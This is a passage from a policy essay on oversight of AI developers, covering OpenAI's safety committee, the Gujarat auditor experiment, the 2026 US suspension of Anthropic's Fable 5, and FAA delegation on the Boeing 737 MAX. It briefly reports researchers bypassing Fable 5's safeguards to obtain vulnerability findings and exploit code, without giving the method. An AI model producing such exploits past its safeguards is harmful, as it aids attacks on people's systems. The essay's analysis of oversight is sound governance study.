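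The committee may have insisted on either delay, agreed to it afterwards, or had little to do with it. Managers may also have held back a model because they expected Kolter to refuse it. A veto can have its full effect this way without anyone using it. But a committee willing to approve anything would leave the same public record. OpenAI could make the two easier to tell apart, without revealing technical details, by publishing each year how many releases the committee had reviewed, delayed and approved with conditions.

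The delays show that OpenAI's own procedures can hold up a valuable product, which many critics of self-policing doubt. But they came while the company was under pressure: it had disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and its president was about to meet Trump. Outsiders cannot tell how the same procedures would perform without that pressure and with a competitor about to release a better model.

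### An internal veto with outside protection

If OpenAI's directors abolished the committee a week before a major release, they would be breaking the conditions they had accepted, and the attorneys general could go to court. The attorneys general would have much less to object to if the directors kept the committee and it approved the same model after a ten-minute discussion. They could ask whether the directors had considered only the mission, but a director can nearly always find a reason why a release serves the mission.

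The attorneys general can therefore keep the veto in place but can do little about how the committee uses it. This arrangement is close to the hypothetical statute that requires a company's own safety officer to sign every release. OpenAI's version adds officials who can demand information and who answer to the public, since California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general.

Even this limited protection distinguishes OpenAI's committee from Anthropic's former promise to pause, which the company could drop without any official's agreement. The other signatories could offer similar protection, for example by signing contracts with a government agency that bar them from changing their committees' powers without its consent. But the attorneys general obtained OpenAI's conditions because OpenAI needed something from them. They have no comparable leverage over Google, Meta or Nvidia,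 which were never charities.

Ownership also limits what a board committee can do. Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta and controls most of its shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors have already found that a legal power can be hard to use. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the right to do this because the nonprofit controlled the business and was set up so that investors could not overrule it.

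Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the company was preparing a sale of staff shares that valued it at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him left the board, but D'Angelo stayed and later joined the safety committee.

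The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and reported in March 2024 that the old board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the crisis is an imperfect test of a safety veto. Employees may resist the removal of a popular chief executive much more than they would resist a six-week delay to one model, and some might support the delay. The old board had also given staff very little explanation, whereas a committee could point to a failed test.

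The directors lost because other people could make their decision too damaging to maintain. A safety committee would face the same danger if it blocked a product that the company's next round of investment depended on. The conditions of 2025 might help, because directors under pressure could say that the law left them no choice, but an attorney general cannot stop engineers from leaving.

### The case for the accord

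The accord's first deadlines fall three months after the signing, while New York City began enforcing its hiring law about nineteen months after passing it. Models can change a great deal in nineteen months, and a company can rewrite a control in days when testers find a new kind of escape. Developers also have most of the people who know how to test these systems. The engineer Shri Narayanan, quoted by NPR, thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

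Supporters can also argue that the accord may lead to law. Its text suggests that it may make sense "over time" to codify the four steps, and a legislature would then have working examples to copy. The 2023 commitments give this argument some support, since a binding order followed them, but that order lasted only fifteen months. The political conditions are also less favourable this time. Biden's administration was already preparing its order when it announced the second round of commitments. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord Trump promised to "never stifle" the technology, and the vice president spoke of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Several bills before Congress would make audits compulsory.

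The main objection is that the company chooses every layer. It designs the controls, employs the internal team, hires the auditor and appoints the directors. The four layers are separate chances to catch a problem only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the internal team, the auditor and the committee each miss one serious problem in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same problem in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of cases, or 1 in 125. Now suppose that in 5% of cases the chief executive is so determined to release a model that none of the three will stand in the way. The chance that a problem gets through becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 0.058, roughly 1 in 17. A fourth or fifth layer under the same chief executive could not bring it below 1 in 20.

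A defender of the accord can reply that an audit is not worthless just because the company hired the auditor. Companies choose their financial auditors too, and investors still rely on audited accounts. The accord's layers closely resemble the checks on an American listed company's accounts, where managers keep the books, internal auditors test them, an outside firm audits them and independent directors oversee the process.

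But Congress strengthened those checks with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after auditors failed to stop accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Independent directors, not managers, must now hire the outside auditor. The auditor applies standards that the company did not write, a federal oversight board inspects the audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord has the same layers but none of these safeguards.

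Supporters of the broad definition can count the accord as governance if the new teams and auditors change what the companies do, and the first evidence could come in 2027. Under the strict definition, the accord would not qualify even if they do, because the companies have only promised to be checked and can withdraw the promise. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also quoted by NPR, wants legal liability and regulation instead. But the companies could supply several of the missing supports without waiting for Congress. Before signing contracts with their auditors, they could have their board committees hire the auditors, specify the assurance level they are paying for, and agree to publish the auditor's conclusion.

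## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

Each signatory of the accord will choose and pay its own auditor, and six companies are too few for an experiment on what difference that makes. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran such an experiment on 473 factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed the terms on which auditors worked at about half of the factories, and measured the accuracy of the audits and the factories' pollution. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to organise outside audits of AI, cites the result as evidence that auditors report more accurately when the audited firm does not pay them. The experiment also tests whether a better audit changes what the audited company does when the auditor has no veto, a question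 that the evidence from New York and Anthropic left mostly open.

### The market for clean reports

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 plants, and can close a plant or have its electricity cut off. In 1996 the state's High Court added a system of private audits because the board's inspections seemed to be failing. Plants that might pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor's team spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report with recommendations to the plant and the board.

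Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win work, despite the board's safeguards. The board certified audit teams and made them renew their certificates every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors very likely did not take all the samples they reported.

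The board's staff thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board did not follow up on them, but the court refused.

### New terms for 233 plants

In 2009 the researchers, working with the board, randomly selected 233 of the plants for a new two-year system. The other 240 carried on as before. The board wrote to the selected plants to inform them of the change. Each now had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, regardless of the report's findings. *Outsider Oversight* describes this pool as government-distributed funding, but the researchers had raised the money for the study.

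Staff from engineering colleges also re-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

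These terms made the auditors fully external, since the plants could no longer choose, pay or replace them. The auditors also had to answer for their accuracy to someone other than the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that an AI auditor's pay should not depend on the result of the audit. The Gujarat bonus is consistent with that advice, because an auditor could earn it whether the pollution reading was high or low, as long as the re-check confirmed it.

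### What the re-checks found

The researchers also re-checked a sample of control plants without warning those plants' auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of control plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but the re-checkers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to look suspicious. The re-checkers also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, apparently because auditors who had not taken a sample wrote down a figure slightly below the limit even when the plant would have passed easily.

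The 7% and 59% are for particles, which were an extreme case. *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, a summary from the International Growth Centre, which helped fund the research, presents them as if they applied to pollution in general. Across all pollutants, the re-checkers found 56% of control readings within the limit, while the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher.

| | Control plants | Plants under the new terms |
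|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checkers' particle readings in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of all readings that auditors reported as compliant | 29 points | about 5 points |
| Readings within the limit in the final survey | 57% | 60% |

The new terms therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The researchers could rule out that the new system had attracted more honest auditors, because some audit firms worked under both sets of terms in the same year. Compared with their own reports under the old terms, these firms reported readings as compliant 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new terms. This is a reason to worry about choosing an AI auditor mainly for its reputation, since the same firms gave different answers depending on who paid them and who checked their work.

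In a survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new terms than at control plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. The researchers argue against the cap because those plants had long records of violations.

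The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, and chance could explain the increase. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were so far above the limit that cutting their pollution did not necessarily bring them under it.

### Why the worst polluters responded

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the board punished violations. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. An honest audit therefore posed little risk to a plant slightly over the limit, but could lead to a plant far over it losing its electricity.

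This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The penalty figures come from the board's own inspections, and the board had mostly ignored audit reports before the experiment, so the plants would have had to expect it to take the new ones more seriously. Some plants may instead have cleaned up because they got better advice. Auditors also recommend ways to reduce pollution, and an auditor who has measured a plant's wastewater can probably advise it better than one who has made up the numbers. The dirtiest plants may also have had the cheapest improvements left to make.

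The experiment also cannot show which of the new terms mattered most, because every selected plant got them together. Reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but it started at the same time for everyone under the new terms. The researchers expected the parts to depend on each other. An assigned auditor whom nobody re-checks can still take a bribe, and a re-checked auditor who needs the plant's business next year still has a reason to be lenient. If nobody checks the work, a higher fee only adds to the auditor's profit. A developer that let an industry body choose its auditor but arranged no re-checks would be using an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment did not test.

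### Twice as many inspections

The same team ran a second experiment at the same time, on the board's inspectors instead of the private auditors (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). The researchers roughly doubled inspections at 480 plants and compared those plants with 480 others. The 960 plants included the 473 from the audit experiment. The inspectors were external to the plants and worked for an authority that could close them, yet the extra visits increased compliance only slightly.

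The board did use its power on individual plants. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes one plant's case from the board's files. After an inspection in September 2008, the plant did nothing. In January 2009 the board ordered it to close, and 16 days later the plant installed new equipment. The inspectors came back twice, the board ordered a second closure in May, and the plant changed its production process. The board let it reopen in June.

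The researchers assigned the extra inspections at random, and they think this is why the inspections did so little. When the board chose where to go, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The random inspections found many more plants slightly above the limit, which the board seldom punished, but no more plants at five or ten times the limit. In the researchers' model of the board's behaviour, inspections assigned by the board cut pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

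The board still knew little about how much most plants polluted. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' own summary in Microeconomic Insights, notes that officials judged a year of pollution from a couple of half-hour spot checks. It compares the board to a police force that impounds the car of one speeding driver in a hundred. The researchers would prefer milder but more certain penalties and better information, and they suggest stronger audits as one way to get that information.

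Honest audits changed the behaviour of the worst polluters even though the board already suspected them, possibly because the board knew where to look but had little evidence. Three day-long audits a year, with readings that officials had some reason to trust, would have added a good deal to what the board could learn from a few short visits.

In another small test, shortly before the final survey, some plants received a letter reminding them of their obligation to stay within the limits. The letter had no significant effect on pollution or compliance, which is consistent with the inspection results.

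### What each definition can claim

In the audit experiment, both groups faced the same pollution limits and a board with the same powers. Only the auditors' terms differed, so the change in terms caused the fall in pollution, though it is less certain why the plants responded. This is good evidence for the broad definition, because plants released less waste in response to what the auditors reported, or what they expected the board to do about it, even though no auditor could stop a plant from operating. The new audits would meet Dafoe's requirement that governance actually shape conduct, while the old ones, which the board ignored, might not.

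Supporters of the strict definition can point out that the reductions occurred among plants that the board was likely to punish. Plants slightly over the limit also got honest auditors but showed no clear improvement. The board had also ordered the plants to accept auditors they had not chosen, which an industry association could have done only as long as its members agreed.

The board later changed the rules permanently. Its leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study. The researchers tentatively estimated that the experimental version cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, although they did not count all the plants' costs. They also warned that the effects might fade after the two years they had measured, for example if re-checkers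 began to collude with auditors.

Neither side can use the experiment to show what honest auditing achieves on its own, because the board could punish plants in both groups. The developer in the invented case has an honest auditor but no regulator to fear, and no plant in the experiment was in that position. The accord's auditors are even further from the arrangement that worked, since companies hire them on the old Gujarat terms and no authority can punish a bad result.

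### From 473 plants to a few developers

Random assignment is easier with many auditors than with a few. In the second year of the experiment, 34 audit firms were working at the plants. Brundage and colleagues warn that few people have the expertise to audit frontier developers, so excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could leave too few auditors. If only three firms were qualified, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same firm again the next year. Those firms might also want to sell the developer other services. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may work better where auditors need a long time to get to know a client, as in finance. That probably applies to frontier developers too.

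*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers a similar system for AI, in which a public body appoints private auditors. According to the paper, this should create fewer conflicts of interest than letting companies hire their own auditors, and provide a wider range of skills than officials have alone. The disadvantages are delays from the extra bureaucracy and weaker access to evidence than a public authority would have. Some auditors might also need security clearances. The Gujarat auditors had little difficulty with access because they only needed to reach a plant's drain and chimney.

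Re-checks would work well for some parts of an AI audit and badly for others. A second team could put the same questions to a saved copy of the same model and compare the answers. This would repeat the original test more closely than the Gujarat re-checks could, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day. But much of the result depends on how skilfully the testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Two honest teams might reach different conclusions, so until testers agree on methods, a large gap between two reports will be poor evidence that anyone lied. A bonus for matching the re-check would also encourage auditors to guess what the other team was likely to try.

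AI also has no equivalent of Gujarat's pollution limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The Gujarat researchers could count false reports of compliance because the law defined compliance, and a plant emitting ten times the limit could expect the board to act if an auditor reported the reading honestly. Developers and governments have not agreed on how much dangerous help a model may give before somebody should stop its release. Without such a limit, a developer would have to guess how bad a result would bring a penalty, even if its auditor were honest.

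## United States release restrictions in 2026: power to stop a model without published rules

In June 2026, the US government acted against one of Anthropic's models without having published any limit, so the company had to guess what was allowed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, after a letter from the Department of Commerce, it withdrew the model from all customers worldwide. The administration later asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and in August it completed a framework for testing new models but kept the text secret.

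### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding software flaws to release to the public. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that the company instead gave it to selected organisations, many of them responsible for critical infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Officials then drafted an executive order under which developers could show such models to the government before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly told him the industry was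 worried that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed version gives it 30, although some industry officials had wanted 14 (BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. The order has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days. They may also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

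Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But this disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore use an existing statute against a model ten days later without breaching the order.

### The letter of 12 June

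Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on the same day. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had given the government a preview before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards.

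Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the licence requirement as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

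Under the letter, American customers could have kept using Fable 5. Anthropic recalled the model worldwide only because it could not separate them from other customers. A developer that checked passports could keep serving Americans under an identical letter, so this veto is less complete than it appeared in June. Forrest points out another limit, that action after release may fail against open-source models. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer cannot switch off their copies.

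### Was using Fable 5 an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security, officials have regularly sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries, including Russia and China. But the letter covered all foreign nationals, and Commerce did not explain in it what military-intelligence use it had in mind. The other provision, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

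Commerce can rely on either provision only if giving someone access to a model is an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". If Anthropic let a French engineer in San Francisco work directly with Fable 5's weights, that would probably count. But a French customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the weights, source code or design. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls and has said that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The essay therefore calls the department's reading "a considerable stretch".

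Commerce could respond that a customer who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to train an imitation, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories do this. The essay replies that programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the definition of a deemed export excludes finished software. A court that accepted the distillation argument would give Commerce power over nearly every American AI service, because nearly all have foreign users.

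### What was wrong with the model?

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the national-security concern in detail, and officials had given their evidence only verbally. Anthropic published a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) after the dispute ended. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

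Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

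A supporter of the directive could accept the test results and still be worried. Fable 5's safeguards were all that kept the abilities of Mythos 5 from the public, and by the third day after launch the government knew of a way past one of them. The next bypass might expose much more. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the lawyer Dilyn Loveless, sets out the security case that when officials think foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to suspend access and settle the technical merits later. Customers lose some weeks of work if the suspension proves unnecessary, but an attack on a hospital's computers may do irreversible harm.

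Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the directive before a House committee in July. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the report, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and was based on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

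Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is compatible with Kessler's testimony, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a model this capable. But Anthropic's account doesn't establish whether the government's testers advised the suspension, were overruled, or did their main work after the letter was sent.

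### Eighteen days

Anthropic negotiated an end to the restrictions. On 26 June Commerce let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for joint research.

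Spencer Fane describes the terms in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Its lawyers are not neutral, since they represented a customer that sued over the directive. Anthropic had committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", so it can still restrict a company that has already done what officials asked. The letter sets no criteria for that decision and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal.

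### The request to OpenAI

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. According to Axios's source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

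OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing a limited preview. Altman publicly called this "bad news" and told staff it was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts that on 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a green light for a broad launch.

The delay lasted twelve days, and no published order required it. The directive to Anthropic was at least a letter, signed by a cabinet secretary, that cited legal provisions. OpenAI received only a request, so there was no order for a court to set aside, and no official had formally refused anything.

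### The unpublished framework

The order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review. They reportedly finished in early August, but CBS News found on 10 September that the White House still had not released the result. The order classified only the test of hacking abilities and did not require secrecy for the rest, such as how a developer asks for a review or how officials choose trusted partners.

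The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to hand over key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Developers who take part presumably know the terms, but a hospital choosing a model or a small company hoping to become a trusted partner cannot look them up.

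### Who runs the testing centre?

CAISI tests frontier models for safety and capabilities, largely under agreements with their developers. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is external to the companies because no developer employs or controls it, but its independence from the president's staff is more doubtful.

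The centre is also weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

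In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the change was needed. On 8 November ABC News reported, citing two former officials, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

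Kratsios and Cairncross run the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Under the October plan, the officials who decide whether to hold a model back would also supervise the centre that judges how dangerous it is. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Officials could also press the centre for findings that hurt a company the White House dislikes.

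Testers and decision-makers can reasonably work in one organisation, as they do at the Food and Drug Administration. But the agency publishes summaries of its decisions on medical devices, so doctors and rival manufacturers can compare the evidence with the decision. As long as CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether a political appointee followed its advice.

### Is this licensing?

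The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". It concedes that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. The best evidence is that OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 but held it back until officials agreed.

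The administration's formal position, set out in the disclaimer in section 3(c), is that the review is voluntary and nobody needs permission to release a model. Axios's source added that officials had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to those of Mythos, not because the administration was becoming stricter in general. In July, a congressman asked Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers now knew his bureau could restrict a model if they bypassed the order's process. His answer made the formal position harder to defend, because a developer can hardly treat a review as optional if skipping it could lead to restrictions.

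Still, no law required OpenAI to wait. Under an ordinary licensing regime, it would have had a form to file, a list of requirements, probably a deadline for a decision, and a way to appeal. The 2026 arrangement gave officials much of a licensing authority's power without requiring them to give the applicant these protections.

People who fear political leverage worry most about that freedom. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee, or secretly demanding changes to what a model may say as a condition of its release. It reports no case of either, but points to the administration's attempts to punish critics' speech and to an executive order against "woke AI". The Pentagon had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over the military's use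 of its models. The think tank still accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that developers are easier to pressure when each negotiates alone, and that a shared standard would help them resist. Both developers negotiated alone in June, each with a valuable model waiting to be released.

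### Did anyone answer for the decisions?

The directive meets most of the strict definition. An authority outside Anthropic made a binding decision that stopped a model already on sale, and the company obeyed within hours although it disagreed. The directive satisfies Dafoe's broad definition because it affected how Anthropic deployed the model. Fukuyama's definition fits less well. He had in mind a government that makes and enforces rules, but here officials enforced a decision about one company's models that was not based on a general rule.

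The strict definition also requires identifiable people to answer for the decision. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms that Lutnick signed the letter, so the public knew whom to ask. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent him twelve questions in a letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had used, who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic must do to get the controls lifted. They also had to ask who in the administration would decide whether to lift them.

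Kessler's appearance in July was accountability in Bovens's sense. Legislators questioned him, he had to justify what his department had done, and he could face consequences. The hearing was about his bureau's budget, and the bureau wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. But he referred the question about evidence to CAISI, an example of the problem of many hands. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve letters like the one to Anthropic, so several officials who might have objected never had to take a position.

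Nobody has answered for the decision to hold back GPT-5.6 even to this extent. The public record does not show which official decided on 8 July that the model was ready, or what had changed since 26 June.

### Courts and elections

Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in a Washington federal court on 23 June to have the directive cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided whether using a model is an export.

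The next case could easily end the same way. A developer loses money every day that its model is offline, so it has good reason to accept terms before a judge can rule, and the government can avoid a ruling by lifting the order in time. Congress has also exempted decisions under the export statute from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves challengers with narrower arguments, such as Legion's argument that Commerce exceeded the statute. A court that accepted this argument would have decided that Commerce lacked the power, but not necessarily whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

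Elections are a weaker check on these decisions. Lutnick serves at the pleasure of a president who cannot be elected again. Voters can punish the president's party in congressional elections, but they must also weigh wars, prices and everything else, and few will base their vote on a twelve-day delay to GPT-5.6. They also cannot judge decisions or rules they have never seen. The text of the letter to Anthropic became public because Bloomberg obtained it.

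Courts and legislators would therefore do better if they had published criteria and reasons to work from. If Commerce had announced that it would suspend any model that outsiders could get to write working exploit code, the rule would, by Anthropic's tests, have covered Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 as well as Fable 5. Officials would have had to suspend them all or admit that the rule was wrong. If Commerce had instead said it would suspend only models that let users do something no other available model could do, Anthropic could have used the same tests to argue that Fable 5 should stay on sale. Without either rule, the tests were embarrassing for the government but did not oblige it to act.

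With published criteria, developers also know what to fix before release. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that no one had seen the directive coming, although Anthropic and other developers had discussed the cyber risks of their models with the administration many times. That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a government power to block dangerous models after outside assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein, a law professor, doubts that Amodei had a "standardless export letter" in mind. Several bills before Congress would give the government a statutory power to block models.

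The administration has a fair argument for keeping its hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass published ones. Officials could still announce which abilities concern them, how much a model must add to what attackers can already do, and how long a review may take. They could also give a short public reason for each suspension and share the full evidence with legislators in private. The four House members offered Lutnick a classified meeting for that purpose.

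## The Boeing 737 MAX: a regulator that relied on the manufacturer's findings

Aviation law gives the US government several things it lacked when it restricted Fable 5, including published standards, a formal application procedure and a clear power to refuse. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of any new type of airliner before it may carry passengers commercially in the United States. The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. FAA engineers knew too little about that software to judge it themselves, partly because the agency had left most of the checking to Boeing's staff.

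### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the safety rules, and the FAA has to find that it does. Congress lets the FAA delegate much of the work of making these findings. At Boeing, the FAA relied on a unit of about 1,500 people inside the company. Some of them, known as authorized representatives, were Boeing employees who made findings on the government's behalf. For example, one Boeing engineer might design a fuel valve, and another would decide for the FAA whether it complied.

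The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, reports that most aviation authorities delegate in some form. The panel thought that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. The FAA intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep for itself anything new or critical to safety.

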